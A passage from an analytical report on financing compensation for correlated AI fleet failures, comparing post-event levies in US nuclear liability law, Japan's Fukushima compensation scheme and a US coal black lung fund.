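A fleet-wide failure can cause large losses even when the correlation between units' losses is low. Suppose the fault in this example causes harm through one unit in every hundred, chosen at random, and each of those 10,000 units does $300,000 of damage. The total is $3 billion, but the correlation between any two units' losses is just under 0.01, because most units harm nobody even in a bad year. The fund's expected loss is $60 per unit, and the standard deviation of the average loss is about $420 per unit, compared with about $4 if the same units caused the same harm independently. If every unit instead did $3,000 of damage in the same failure, ρ would be 1 and the million units would count as a single independent unit.

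*The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) found this effect in American flood insurance claims. Claims in two randomly chosen counties had an average correlation of only 0.04, which an insurer could easily overlook. The average correlation between the total claims of two separate random groups of 500 counties was 0.71.

They also calculated how such correlations affect prices. Their model insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a loss, and aims to keep its chance of insolvency to 0.5% or less. If losses are independent, it must charge 1.26 times the expected loss. A correlation of 0.001 raises that to 1.85 times, and a correlation of 0.01 to 3.58 times, a price at which no homeowner in the model would find the insurance worth buying.

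The effective number understates the danger for an AI fleet because it matches only the variance. Kousky and Cooke assume that total claims roughly follow a bell curve, but the invented fund has a 98% chance of owing nothing in a given year and a 2% chance of owing $3 billion. To keep its chance of insolvency in the first year below 0.5%, it would need the entire $3 billion from the start, which is $3,000 per unit, or 50 times the expected loss. Kousky and Cooke warn that the same small correlation requires much more capital when severe losses tend to happen together.

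Nagaraj and Lee simulated the difference for AI agents. To cover recoverable financial losses with 99% confidence, a single agent needed $2,245 of capital. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, this fell to $153 per agent, but when the agents shared one model, it fell only to $782. Pooling therefore reduced the capital needed per agent by about two-thirds in the shared-model fleet, but that fleet still needed roughly five times as much as the independent one. The exact numbers depend on how strongly they assumed that attacks would coincide.

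The assumption that ρ is 0.01 is hard to check. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) attributes most of the correlation between cyber policies to shared technology and suppliers. An insurer can look for these, but needs a history of losses to estimate ρ from them. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds no AI loss data for estimating how strongly extreme losses coincide, and suggests using data on cloud outages, supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases instead. Until someone does this convincingly, 0.01 is only illustrative.

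### Interest and the wait for payment

If the invented fund earned 3% interest a year, about what California's wildfire fund earns on its investments, it would reach $3 billion in about 22 years instead of 30. The chance of a failure before then would drop from 45% to about 36%. But after five years, interest would have added only $31 million, so it would hardly reduce the shortfall from an early failure.

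If the fund has to borrow, the levy must also cover interest. Suppose a government lends the missing $2.5 billion at 4%. Repaying it in ten years would raise the levy on a full base from $250 to about $308. On the base that falls to 20% and recovers to 60%, the levy would rise from $481 to about $608. The second increase is proportionally larger because more of the money comes in late, after interest has built up.

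Interest also reduces the largest debt a levy can repay. With b at 0.0005, the reduced base could raise $2.6 billion in ten years, only $100 million more than the debt. Any interest rate above about 0.65% uses up that margin, so at 4% no levy can repay the debt in time, not even the $804 one. With b at 0.001, interest extends repayment from 18 years to about 32, and a lender could reasonably doubt that the industry would still exist in the same form by then. The natural comparison for these costs is the price of insuring the same $3 billion in advance.

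If nobody lends to the fund, the victims have to wait. On the reduced base, a levy of $481 would raise only $192 million in the first two years. With that money and its savings, the fund could have paid 23% of the $3 billion by then, and it would not reach half until nearly five years after the failure. The last victims would be paid after ten years, and without interest their money would be worth less than the harm they suffered.

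The fund would not need all the money at once, because claims take time to settle. In January 2026, PG&E, another California utility, had still not settled about $5 million of its estimated $1.325 billion in claims from an October 2019 fire. Slow settlement gives a fund time to collect levies, but it does not help people who need to replace a home or pay for medical care in the first year.

Such people may accept less to be paid sooner. Southern California Edison opened a compensation programme nine months after the Eaton Fire, and anyone who accepts an offer gives up the right to sue. CBS News' *SoCal Edison pays Eaton Fire victims more than $314 million* reports that the company had paid that sum out of $743 million in offers. Consumer advocates and victims' lawyers told KESQ that the offers may cover only 53% to 73% of the cost of rebuilding. The lawyers have an interest in victims going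 to court, and Edison points to a survey in which 82% of 120 paid participants viewed the programme favourably. But the survey excluded people who rejected offers, and suing would have meant a long wait, since the first test trial was set for January 2027, two years after the fire.

These delays came from valuing claims and settling who was liable, not from a lack of money, since the wildfire fund had about $14 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2025. An AI fund would also have to value claims and settle liability, and if it were short of cash, victims with approved claims would then have to wait for the levy.

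## The United States charges each nuclear reactor after an accident

A scheme that cannot save fast enough to pay for its first disaster could instead bill its contributors afterward. American nuclear law has worked this way since 1975. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has amended many times, the owner of every large reactor must help pay for a severe accident at any other. The law charges owners per reactor through a post-event assessment and keeps no reserve.

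### Who pays, and in what order

If a reactor releases radioactive material, the site's own insurance is the first to pay neighbors' claims for illness, damaged property and the cost of living away from home. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* section, the amount of this insurance depends on what private insurers will sell. According to the American Nuclear Society, a site with large reactors has had to carry $500 million since January 2024, regardless of how many reactors it has. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million.

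If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all participating reactors cover the excess, paying an equal share for each reactor, up to about $158 million per reactor. The law calls this charge a retrospective premium. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 participating reactors, so the charge can raise up to $15.0 billion. If that is not enough, the owners pay a surcharge of up to 5% towards the remaining claims and legal costs.

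| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can supply for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158.0 million each | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed sum |

The first three rows add up to about $16.3 billion. The Commission describes the owners' layer as containing about $15 billion, but the layer is a duty to pay and holds no money.

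The owners also pay in instalments, because the law limits the retrospective premium to $24.7 million per reactor in any year, or about $2.3 billion from all 95 reactors. A $10 billion accident would leave $9.5 billion after the site insurance, or $100 million per reactor, which the owners would need just over four years to pay. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. In the first year, the site insurance and the premiums could together supply only about $2.8 billion, however large the accident. The Congressional Research Service notes that the yearly limit protects the owners' finances but may slow payments to victims.

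The $16.3 billion also caps the whole industry's liability for one accident, including that of companies that designed or supplied the reactor. Victims could not claim damages above the cap from their own insurers, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. They would depend on Congress, which has promised in the Act to seek "full and prompt compensation" but has not said where the money would come from.

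### How the reactors replaced the Treasury

The Commission reviewed the scheme for Congress in 2021. Its chairman, Hanson, voted to approve a late draft of the review, which accompanies his *Response Sheet* (2021). The final version appeared in December as *The Price-Anderson Act*, by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021).

According to the draft, private insurers in 1957 would cover only $60 million per accident, so the federal government promised another $500 million. In 1975 Congress added a retrospective premium, a charge of $5 million per reactor after an accident, and let the total replace the government's promise as more reactors were licensed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the eightieth large reactor in November 1982. The premiums then totalled $400 million and site insurance had reached $160 million, which together matched the original $560 million. From then on,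 the government owed nothing for an accident at a large reactor unless Congress chose to pay.

Congress raised the premium to $63 million in 1988 and to $95.8 million in 2005, and regular adjustments for inflation have since brought it to $158 million. In its 2021 report, the Commission recommended extending the Act for ten years instead of the usual twenty, largely because new reactor designs were coming, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065. That date determines which new reactors may come under the Act, while reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate.

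### Reactors that close before an accident

Every reactor carries the same charge, so the size of the layer depends on the number of reactors. In 2021, each retirement removed about $138 million from the layer, roughly 1% of the total. At current rates, each retirement removes up to $165.9 million. The number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

Inflation adjustments to the premium hide how the layer shrinks as the number of reactors falls. The Congressional Research Service (2018) counted 102 participating reactors at $121.3 million each, or about $12.4 billion. By 2025 there were seven fewer reactors, yet the layer had grown by a fifth in nominal dollars. The premium's real value has barely changed since 1988, so the layer's real size has fallen with the number of reactors. In 2019 dollars, the cover available for one accident fell about 15%, from $15.86 billion in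 1988 to $13.4 billion in October 2020.

The draft that Hanson approved predicted that this would continue. Owners planned to close eight more reactors by 2025, and a government forecast implied that about 79 would be left by 2050, enough for $11.3 billion of cover at the rates of the time. So far the forecast has been too pessimistic. The Commission counted 94 operating reactors in July 2025, the same number as in October 2020, partly because owners reversed plans to close four reactors after states agreed to pay them for carbon-free electricity. Public money therefore helped to maintain the number of reactors that fund the scheme, although its supporters praise it for costing the public almost nothing.

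Small reactors could reduce the base even if nuclear power grows. Owners pay no retrospective premium for a reactor below 100 megawatts. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, which would add 462 megawatts of capacity but no money to the layer. Owners do pay for somewhat larger reactors, but a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as a single reactor, so its owner would owe at most $165.9 million rather than six times that. Any per-unit charge needs a rule for what counts as a unit, and this rule favours small reactors.

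### Reactors that close after an accident

How a levy treats units that stop working after the bill exists matters more for AI. Price-Anderson charges the premium on each licensed reactor, not on the electricity it generates, so a reactor that shuts for six months of inspections owes as much as one that runs throughout. The base loss δ from such a temporary shutdown is zero.

Permanent closure does not automatically release the owner either. The Act treats large reactors the same whether they are operating or in decommissioning, which means being dismantled and having their sites cleaned. A closed reactor leaves the scheme when the Commission grants it an exemption. The 95 participants in 2025 were the 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1 in California, which is closed but still liable for premiums. Most closed reactors appear to have obtained exemptions, since 25 were in decommissioning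 in 2020 and only one closed reactor was still in the scheme in 2025. The draft describes a proposed rule that would let closed reactors that meet certain criteria withdraw without applying individually.

An owner therefore could not escape a bill just by switching its reactor off. It might ask for an exemption after the accident and argue that this cancelled the remaining instalments. That argument looks weak, because an exemption relieves the owner of covering future accidents, while the premium pays for one that happened when the reactor was still in the scheme. No accident has yet required a retrospective premium, so the question has never come up. The oil treaty leaves less room for dispute because it bases its charge on the previous year's oil.

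In the earlier example of a million AI units, fixing the debt on the day of the fault would keep the charge at $250 a year for each unit in service that day, even if most of them later stopped running. An ordinary levy would need to be $481.

This works for reactors partly because their owners are easy to find. Decommissioning may take up to 60 years, and the owner needs a licence until it is finished, so the Commission can keep demanding payment long after the reactor has shut down. An AI agent leaves no site to clean up, and a customer who cancels a subscription may be hard to bill for last year's use. An AI scheme that fixed its debts in this way would therefore probably have to charge developers or large operators.

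### Owners that cannot pay

An owner still owes the charge after its reactor closes, but the debt can be collected only if the owner remains solvent. American Nuclear Insurers, the insurance pool that sells the site cover, has agreed to advance up to $30 million if owners default after one accident, or up to $60 million after more than one, and may recover the money from the defaulters with interest. But $30 million is little more than one reactor's annual instalment, and an owner with ten reactors would owe $247 million a year.

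The Commission also described itself in 1977 as the "guarantor of the retrospective premium". On that basis, it charges owners of large reactors an annual fee even though the government no longer insures them. The minimum fee is $100. The Commission spends about $45 collecting it and, at the time of the draft, was considering whether to stop collecting it.

Defaults might be rare in normal conditions. The draft's analysis of company accounts from 2018 found that owners could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year, and that smaller owners and those with several reactors might struggle above $50 million. The current limit of $24.7 million is close to the bottom of this range. But those accounts cover a year when the reactors were running and selling electricity.

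A severe accident could leave many owners unable to pay at once. When the Commission reported in 2021, 19 American reactors had the same reactor and containment design as the units that melted down at Fukushima. If an accident exposed a flaw in this design and the Commission ordered all 19 to stop, a fifth of the participating reactors would have no income, but their owners would still owe a total of about $470 million a year. The Basel Committee calls this specific wrong-way risk. The fixed debt does not remove the risk, but it means that any shortfall would come from owners defaulting rather than from smaller bills.

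A reactor owner may be more likely to default if it is a limited liability company. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a review by Congress's auditors, examined the insurance rules for plants owned by such companies. Creditors of a limited liability company generally cannot reach its parent's assets. If the company's main asset is a reactor that has been ordered to stay shut, it may have little to pay with, and the victims would face the same obstacle as an AI fund that could charge Cruise but not its parent, General Motors.

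Simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima, could also multiply the bills. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the industry's liability limit would rise to $47.8 billion, because each reactor would bring its own round of premiums. Every owner would then owe nearly $500 million per reactor. The draft applies the yearly limit to each accident separately, so the instalments could reach $74 million a year, well above the level at which, according to the draft, some owners would have difficulty paying. Owners would therefore be less likely to pay in full, even though the cover would be three times as large on paper.

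### Three Mile Island

The largest American claim came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours of the governor advising pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced people money for food and lodging and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, which some did. The insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses.

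The insurers paid about $71 million in total, $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. All the money came from the site insurance, which was $140 million at the time according to the Commission's backgrounder and $160 million according to the draft. The requirement rose from $140 million to $160 million during 1979, so the two figures may refer to different months. Either way, the accident used about half of the site insurance and none of the reactor owners' money. Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, but the Act does not cover damage to the owner's own site.

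This record is good evidence for the site insurance, which reached families within days. Supporters often cite it as proof that the whole scheme works, but it does not show whether the owners of 95 reactors would together pay several billion dollars a year, or what the Commission would do if some refused. The closest thing to a rehearsal was a five-day exercise in South Carolina in 2015. Officials came away with a list of follow-up tasks relating to the Act, though the Commission saw no need to change the law.

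The insurers have a less impressive record on smaller claims. Between 1957 and 2018 they handled claims from 243 alleged incidents, not all of them under policies that the Act requires, and paid about $522 million. About $371 million of this went on investigating and contesting claims, and ten class actions account for $291 million. The insurers argue that the expense was justified because the courts exposed claims with no basis in law or fact. Even if they are right, the site insurance covers legal costs as well as compensation, so spending on lawsuits leaves less money for victims.

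### Whether the cap is a subsidy

According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of the Act object that the cap spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents and so gives nuclear power an unfair advantage over other sources of electricity. The draft gives them some support. It compiles estimates of the off-site cost of the costliest accident at each of eight reactors, taken from studies the owners submitted with their licence renewal applications. The estimates range from about $6 billion at Nine Mile Point 1 in New York to $56.8 billion at Fermi 2 in Michigan, and four exceed the present cap of $16.3 billion.

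The industry's usual reply, that nobody has had to pay, is a poor argument because a promise to pay can be valuable even if it is never called on. A family has to pay for fire insurance even if its house never burns down. The American Nuclear Society described the scheme in 2013 as insurance that the commercial sector provides "at no cost to the public or the government", according to World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted*. Senator McClure told Congress much the same in 1985.

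The value of the promise depends on how likely such accidents are. The study for Fermi 2 put the chance of its $56.8 billion accident at 0.00072% a year, or about once in 140,000 years. The cap would leave $40.5 billion of that loss uncovered. Multiplied by the probability, this comes to about $290,000 a year, roughly a quarter of what the owner of a one-reactor site pays for its first $500 million of insurance. The subsidy is small on these figures, but the calculation includes only one kind of accident and uses the owner's estimate of the odds. If the accident were a hundred times more likely, the figure would be $29 million a year. A private insurer would also charge far more than the expected loss, because of the capital it would have to hold.

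The cap may also affect safety. The draft acknowledges that an owner has less financial reason to prevent a very large release if its liability is the same as for a smaller one. The equal split adds to the problem because, in an accident that reached the cap, the owner at fault would pay the same $165.9 million per reactor as every other owner, or about 1% of the total. It would still have reason to prevent an accident, since it would also lose its reactor and face an enormous clean-up, but those losses have little to do with how many people the accident harms.

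The best defence of the cap is that the shared layer might not exist without it. At a Senate hearing in 2002, a witness for American Nuclear Insurers asked how many utilities would accept joint responsibility for an accident without a limit. He pointed out that a company in New York has to pay towards an accident in California. The insurers benefit from the cap, but the point is sound, and it would apply equally to AI developers who had to pay for a rival's mistakes. It justifies limiting what each innocent owner pays, but not giving the owner at fault the same limit.

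Removing that owner's protection would raise more money only up to the company's value, which is the problem Shavell described. Fukushima's operator accepted unlimited liability to victims and still needed the Japanese government's help to pay them.

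## Japan's reactors stopped and the levy had to find other payers

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco). Japan had 54 power reactors, and within fourteen months all had stopped. Most shut for routine inspections and then could not restart while the government rewrote the safety rules. Two reactors at Oi, in western Japan, ran from July 2012 until September 2013, then none ran until August 2015.

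Japan's nuclear industry has come closer than any other to the position of the hypothetical driverless fleet, with an enormous bill and no working units to charge for it. The cause was different. Only one plant released radiation over its neighbours, but the accident discredited the rules under which all the plants ran, so the other reactors stopped too and the levy lost its entire base.

### Unlimited liability and ¥120 billion of cover

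Japanese law makes a reactor's operator liable for all nuclear damage, whether or not the operator was careless, and sets no cap. The law has an exemption for exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government did not apply it to the tsunami. The government also did not let Tepco go bankrupt. *An Analysis of the Committee on Tepco Reform and the 1F Problem* (Sadamatsu, 2020) describes a scheme that kept the company in business so that it could keep paying, and compares it to the state finance that supported Chisso, the company responsible for the mercury poisoning at Minamata.

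Operators also had to arrange cover in advance, through private insurance for ordinary accidents and a state indemnity for earthquakes and tsunamis. *Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident Compensation*, Matsukubo's critical account from the anti-nuclear group CNIC, puts this cover at ¥120 billion. By March 2026 Tepco had paid ¥11.68 trillion (roughly $75 billion) in compensation, nearly a hundred times the cover, according to findings by Japan's Board of Audit reported in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Recovery of State Funds for Tepco Compensation in Fiscal 2050 at the Earliest* (2026). About ¥7.94 trillion went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and the rest reimbursed public authorities for removing and storing contaminated soil.

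Five months after the accident, Japan's parliament created a public body, the Facilitation Corporation, to supply the money Tepco lacked. The *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011) lets the Corporation give an operator grants, lend to it, buy its shares or guarantee its debts. The Act also applies to damage that occurred before it came into force, so other nuclear companies had to start contributing to the cost of Tepco's accident.

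### How the money reaches victims

The state gives the Corporation special bonds that pay no interest and cannot be sold. They work like a line of credit. When Tepco expects to run short, it asks the Corporation for a grant. The Corporation cashes in bonds for that amount and passes the money to Tepco, which pays the claimants. Tepco has made these requests about once a month. On February 22, 2023, it received ¥21.0 billion in response to its 133rd request (Tepco, *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation*, 2023).

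Each time the Corporation cashes in bonds, the state borrows the money from banks for a year at a time. Victims therefore do not have to wait for the contributions to come in.

Tepco receives a grant, not a loan, so it has to return only the money it doesn't need for claims. The state recovers its money through the Corporation, which pays its yearly surplus to the Treasury. The surplus comes mainly from general contributions by all nuclear operators and a special contribution from Tepco alone. The Corporation also holds Tepco shares, bought for ¥1 trillion, which it hopes to sell at a profit. The state also pays the Corporation for storing contaminated soil, so part of the money the Treasury gets back came from the state.

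The general contributions are officially meant to prepare the industry for future accidents, but Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy acknowledges in *Measures for Past Nuclear Compensation and Decommissioning Accounting Costs* (2020) that they currently pay for Fukushima. The Act sends the Corporation's surplus to the Treasury until the state has recovered its outlay, so the Corporation has little chance to build a reserve. If another plant had a severe accident before then, the state would probably have to lend again.

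### Contributions from idle reactors

Each year the Corporation sets the total it needs from the industry and assigns each operator a percentage. Matsukubo reports that the yearly total was ¥163 billion up to fiscal 2019 (Japanese fiscal years start in April). The Corporation based this sum on the large utilities' profits before the accident and divided it according to the capacity of their nuclear facilities. The earliest payments were probably smaller, since the energy agency expected only ¥1.3 trillion in total by the end of fiscal 2019.

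An idle reactor therefore counts as much as a working one. The table compares these contributions with a hypothetical charge of ¥0.57 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) on nuclear electricity. That charge would have raised ¥163 billion from the electricity that Japan's reactors produced in fiscal 2010, the last year before the shutdowns. The output figures are approximate.

| Fiscal year | Reactors | Nuclear output (billion kWh) | General contributions | Revenue at ¥0.57 per kWh |
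|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 54 available | 288 | None, before the scheme | ¥163 billion |
| 2013 | 2 running until September | 9 | ¥163 billion | ¥5 billion |
| 2014 | None running | 0 | ¥163 billion | Nothing |
| 2015 | First restarts from August | 9 | ¥163 billion | ¥5 billion |
| 2019 | 9 back in use | 64 | ¥163 billion | ¥36 billion |

From fiscal 2013 to 2015 the operators contributed ¥489 billion, but the charge on output would have raised only about ¥10 billion. To collect the full amount in fiscal 2013, the Corporation would have had to charge about ¥18 per kWh, more than thirty times the original rate. In fiscal 2014, no rate would have raised anything. A charge per running reactor would have failed in the same way.

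The utilities could pay because they still sold electricity, which they generated mainly from gas, coal and oil. Their customers also paid much of the contribution. Matsukubo reports that seven of the nine large utilities he compares included it in the costs on which they based their prices. An AI developer with a single product would have no sales income if it had to withdraw that product. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, is more like a Japanese utility because it could pay from its other businesses.

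The Japanese method also works when reactors close for good. By 2020, seven companies had decided to retire 15 reactors in addition to the six at Fukushima Daiichi, according to the energy agency's *On the Decommissioning Accounting System* (2020). These 21 reactors were 39% of the original 54. Unlike in the United States, a retirement may change each company's share without changing the total, because the Corporation sets the total separately. Companies that used to operate reactors must also contribute.

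Even so, the total can fall. The Act requires the Corporation to raise enough for its work without endangering the electricity supply or placing an extreme burden on users. A minister must approve both the total and the shares. Companies that cannot reduce their contributions by shutting down reactors can ask the Corporation and the minister for a lower bill.

### The 2020 charge on electricity users

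In April 2016 Japan opened its whole retail electricity market to competition. Households could then avoid the contributions by leaving the large utilities for new suppliers that owned no reactors and did not have to pay them. The compensation scheme could therefore lose payers even if every reactor restarted.

The government responded by charging for the use of the grid. Every electricity supplier has to pay the local grid company to deliver its power, so customers can't avoid the charge by changing supplier. Matsukubo objects that the government could do this only because the grid remained a monopoly. The monopoly also makes the charge hard to escape. AI has no equivalent that all users must pay for. Legislators could add a charge to car registrations or cloud computing bills, but many people who paid it would never have used the faulty product.

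The energy agency justified the charge by calculating what operators should have saved before 2011. Contributions in fiscal 2015 came to about ¥1,070 per kilowatt of reactor capacity, measured as heat output. The agency multiplied this rate by the capacity of all Japanese reactors summed over each year from 1966 to 2010, about 3.5 billion kilowatt-years, and got about ¥3.8 trillion. It then subtracted the ¥1.3 trillion that operators were expected to have contributed by March 2020, which left about ¥2.4 trillion after rounding.

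The government made this sum the maximum and decided to collect it over about 40 years, at roughly ¥60 billion a year. The agency estimated that this would add ¥0.07 per kWh to bills, or ¥18 a month for a standard household. Raising ¥60 billion a year at that rate requires a levy on about 860 billion kWh, which is three times what the reactors produced in fiscal 2010 and does not shrink when a reactor stops.

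Grid companies collect the money and pass it to the nuclear operators, which pay it to the Corporation. In its *Application for Approval of the Compensation Charge* (2020), Hokkaido Electric asked to recover ¥50.0 billion this way over 40 years, including ¥6.25 billion in the first five. Because of the coronavirus pandemic, the company was considering holding its retail prices steady even if its grid charges rose.

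Collection began in the second half of fiscal 2020. In fiscal 2021, the first full year, users paid ¥61 billion through the grid. The Corporation had cut the operators' own contributions by ¥29.3 billion, from ¥163 billion, so it received about ¥195 billion in total instead of ¥224 billion. Almost half of the users' money therefore replaced operators' contributions, and the rest sped up the repayment.

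Matsukubo discovered this reduction, and the government confirmed the figures in reply to a member of parliament. According to the Corporation's minutes, the utilities complained that competition had made business difficult. But Matsukubo calculates that six of them continued to charge customers for the old, higher contributions and kept the difference, a total of ¥25.8 billion. He has an interest in making the industry look bad, and the breakdown by company is partly his own estimate. The reduction itself is well established, and it weakens the government's case that users were covering a shortfall from earlier years.

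In Matsukubo's figures, most companies now paid about 80% of their earlier contributions, but Chubu Electric paid 102.8%. Chubu had retired two reactors before the accident and so received a smaller share in 2011. Matsukubo suspects that the Corporation had removed that discount. If so, Chubu was paying more because it had closed old reactors early. A scheme that ignores closures protects its income, but it may also charge a company for units that can no longer cause an accident.

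Some costs of dismantling reactors have moved to the grid as well. Since 2017, Tepco's grid company has been able to use its efficiency savings to help pay for the clean-up at Fukushima Daiichi instead of lowering its charges. The regulator can order it to lower its charges if, for example, three or more other grid companies lower theirs, according to the Electricity and Gas Market Surveillance Commission's *Overview of Ex-post Evaluation in Light of Decommissioning Contributions*. Users in Tepco's area may therefore pay for part of the clean-up without their bills going up.

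### What the state has recovered

According to Board of Audit figures reported by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, by March 2026 the state had provided Tepco with ¥11.50 trillion and the Treasury had received ¥3.58 trillion back, about 31%, which left ¥7.92 trillion to recover. General contributions, including the money from grid users, have stayed at ¥194.6 billion a year since fiscal 2021. Tepco's share is ¥67.5 billion.

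Tepco's special contribution has been much less steady. The Act sets it at the "highest possible amount" that would not disrupt the electricity supply, given the company's finances. It averaged ¥61.1 billion a year up to fiscal 2021. High fuel prices then pushed Tepco into a loss, and the Corporation asked for nothing for fiscal 2022. It asked for ¥230 billion for fiscal 2023, ¥70 billion for 2024 and ¥40 billion for 2025. The firm responsible for the accident pays least when its finances are weakest, which protects it from insolvency but delays repayment to the state.

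The bill is also still growing. Tepco's estimate of the total compensation it will pay rose from ¥12.3 trillion in August 2021 to ¥13.8 trillion by March 2026. One reason is that an official panel widened the compensation for mental suffering in December 2022, after victims won group lawsuits. Tepco then had to find about 1.48 million people who were due more money. Losses from the release of treated water into the sea, which began in 2023, have added about ¥90 billion so far. The state has raised the limit on its bonds from ¥9 trillion to ¥13.5 trillion and then ¥15.4 trillion.

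Nobody could have worked out the right charge per reactor in 2011. Japan has kept yearly contributions fairly low and extended the repayment period as needed to cover the total cost, rather than setting a maximum charge per reactor as American law does.

The Board of Audit calculated that the state would recover the full ¥15.4 trillion in fiscal 2050 if everything went to plan. Special contributions would have to rise to ¥50 billion a year and then to ¥100 billion from fiscal 2033, and the Corporation would have to sell its Tepco shares for ¥4 trillion. That requires an average price of ¥1,500 a share, but the average in fiscal 2025 was ¥615. If the shares sold at the lower price and special contributions stayed at ¥40 billion a year, recovery would take until fiscal 2065.

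Other payers bear part of the cost if Tepco pays slowly. If the shares reach the target price but the special contribution stays at ¥40 billion, recovery ends in fiscal 2054 and Tepco pays about ¥609 billion less in total than under the plan. The state still recovers the same sum, so the general contributions must cover the difference, and the other operators and grid users would pay them for several more years. The Board asked the Corporation to explain why when it does not seek a special contribution.

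These projections leave out the interest on the state's borrowing, which taxpayers cover. The interest came to only ¥50.8 billion over the first fifteen years because rates were close to zero for most of that time. At the average rate in March 2026, 1.287%, it would cost about ¥102 billion a year. That is two and a half times Tepco's latest special contribution and more than half of what the general contributions raise. An earlier audit, which Matsukubo cites, estimated the state's total interest at ¥132 billion to ¥218 billion. Two more years at ¥102 billion a year would bring the total above that range.

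### Whether the right people paid

Victims received most of the money while who should pay was still in dispute. If Tepco had gone bankrupt in 2011, evacuees would have had to compete with its banks and bondholders for whatever was left. The company also had to keep supplying an area that uses about 30% of Japan's electricity. Parliament could perhaps have paid victims directly and let Tepco fail, but it would have had to set up a claims system and rescue the electricity business at the same time.

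Some people were paid late or incompletely, and a larger fund would not have solved these problems. In August 2026, more than fifteen years after the accident, 176 people who had fled to Hokkaido settled a lawsuit against Tepco. According to nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026), a reposted Japan Times report, their lawyers called the undisclosed sum "not sufficient", and the plaintiffs' leader said they accepted because they were exhausted. Tepco has also been unable to send claim forms for the additional compensation to about 60,000 people, mostly because it does not know where they live.

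The wider charge is harder to defend. The energy agency argues that before 2011 everyone bought electricity at a price that left out the cost of preparing for an accident. If only the large utilities' customers paid now, people who had switched supplier would escape a cost they had helped create. This argument is reasonable for people who bought electricity for decades and switched in 2016. It is much weaker for someone born in 2011, who will pay the charge until about 2060. The charge also misses some who benefited from the low price, such as a factory that used a lot of cheap power and closed in 2009.

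Matsukubo adds that no ordinary business could later bill its customers for costs it had forgotten to include. His objection applies even though each household pays only a small sum. Small charges spread over millions of people attract little attention, which may be one reason the operators' own contributions could fall without much public argument.

Other nuclear operators also have a complaint, because they did not cause the accident and never agreed to insure Tepco. The agency's 2016 cost plan put compensation to victims at ¥7.9 trillion, of which Tepco would pay ¥3.9 trillion and the other large utilities ¥3.7 trillion. New suppliers would pay only ¥0.24 trillion through the grid, since the agency assumed they would have a tenth of the market. The other utilities did have some connection to the risk, as they had run reactors under the same rules and benefited from the same lack of saving.

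Their contributions also do little for safety, because the Corporation sets each company's share by the size of its nuclear business, regardless of its tsunami defences. A charge on grid users has no effect on an operator's precautions. The expectation of rescue could reduce safety, because lenders and shareholders have less reason to question risks if they believe the state will keep the company going.

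The courts have added little personal liability. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former Tepco executives to pay ¥13 trillion to the company. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have foreseen such a large tsunami (*The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*). The Supreme Court had ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable.

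Still, other operators could see that the accident was very expensive for Tepco. The government estimates the total cost, including the clean-up of the plant, at ¥23.4 trillion and expects Tepco to bear about ¥17 trillion, according to The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). The state took control of the company. Tepco lost ¥454.2 billion in the year to March 2026 after more than ¥900 billion in charges for decommissioning, as Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026) reports. Other utilities lost years of nuclear output without having had an accident, which gives every operator a strong reason to prevent the next one. Nobody has measured whether the compensation scheme made any of them less careful.

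The rescue has also given the state a financial interest in Tepco's success. The government needs Tepco's share price to more than double, and it also decides whether the company's reactors are safe enough to run. Tepco expects each reactor that restarts at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant to add about ¥100 billion to its yearly profit. The Japan News editorial *TEPCO’s Restructuring Plan* (2026) calls the restarts the cornerstone of Tepco's finances and doubts that the company can easily find the ¥500 billion a year it is supposed to pay towards the accident. The first of these reactors restarted in January 2026, but a malfunction soon forced it to shut down again.

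## A coal levy sank into debt while a bank levy recovered

Japan's government lends against decades of future contributions from the utilities. Two American funds also relied on future levies to cover large bills. The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, which pays disabled coal miners, has borrowed from the Treasury in almost every year since 1979 and is still in debt. The fund that insures bank deposits fell below zero in 2009 but recovered within two years without borrowing from the Treasury.

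### A tax on each ton of coal

Black lung is an incurable scarring of the lungs that miners develop from breathing coal dust, usually over many years. *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo, 2023) explains who pays when the disease disables a miner. The last coal company that employed the miner normally pays first, and this duty works as a retention. The trust fund takes over if that company has disappeared, cannot pay, or has not paid within 30 days. In 2023, a miner with no dependants received $737.90 a month and a miner with three or more received $1,475.80, plus medical care.

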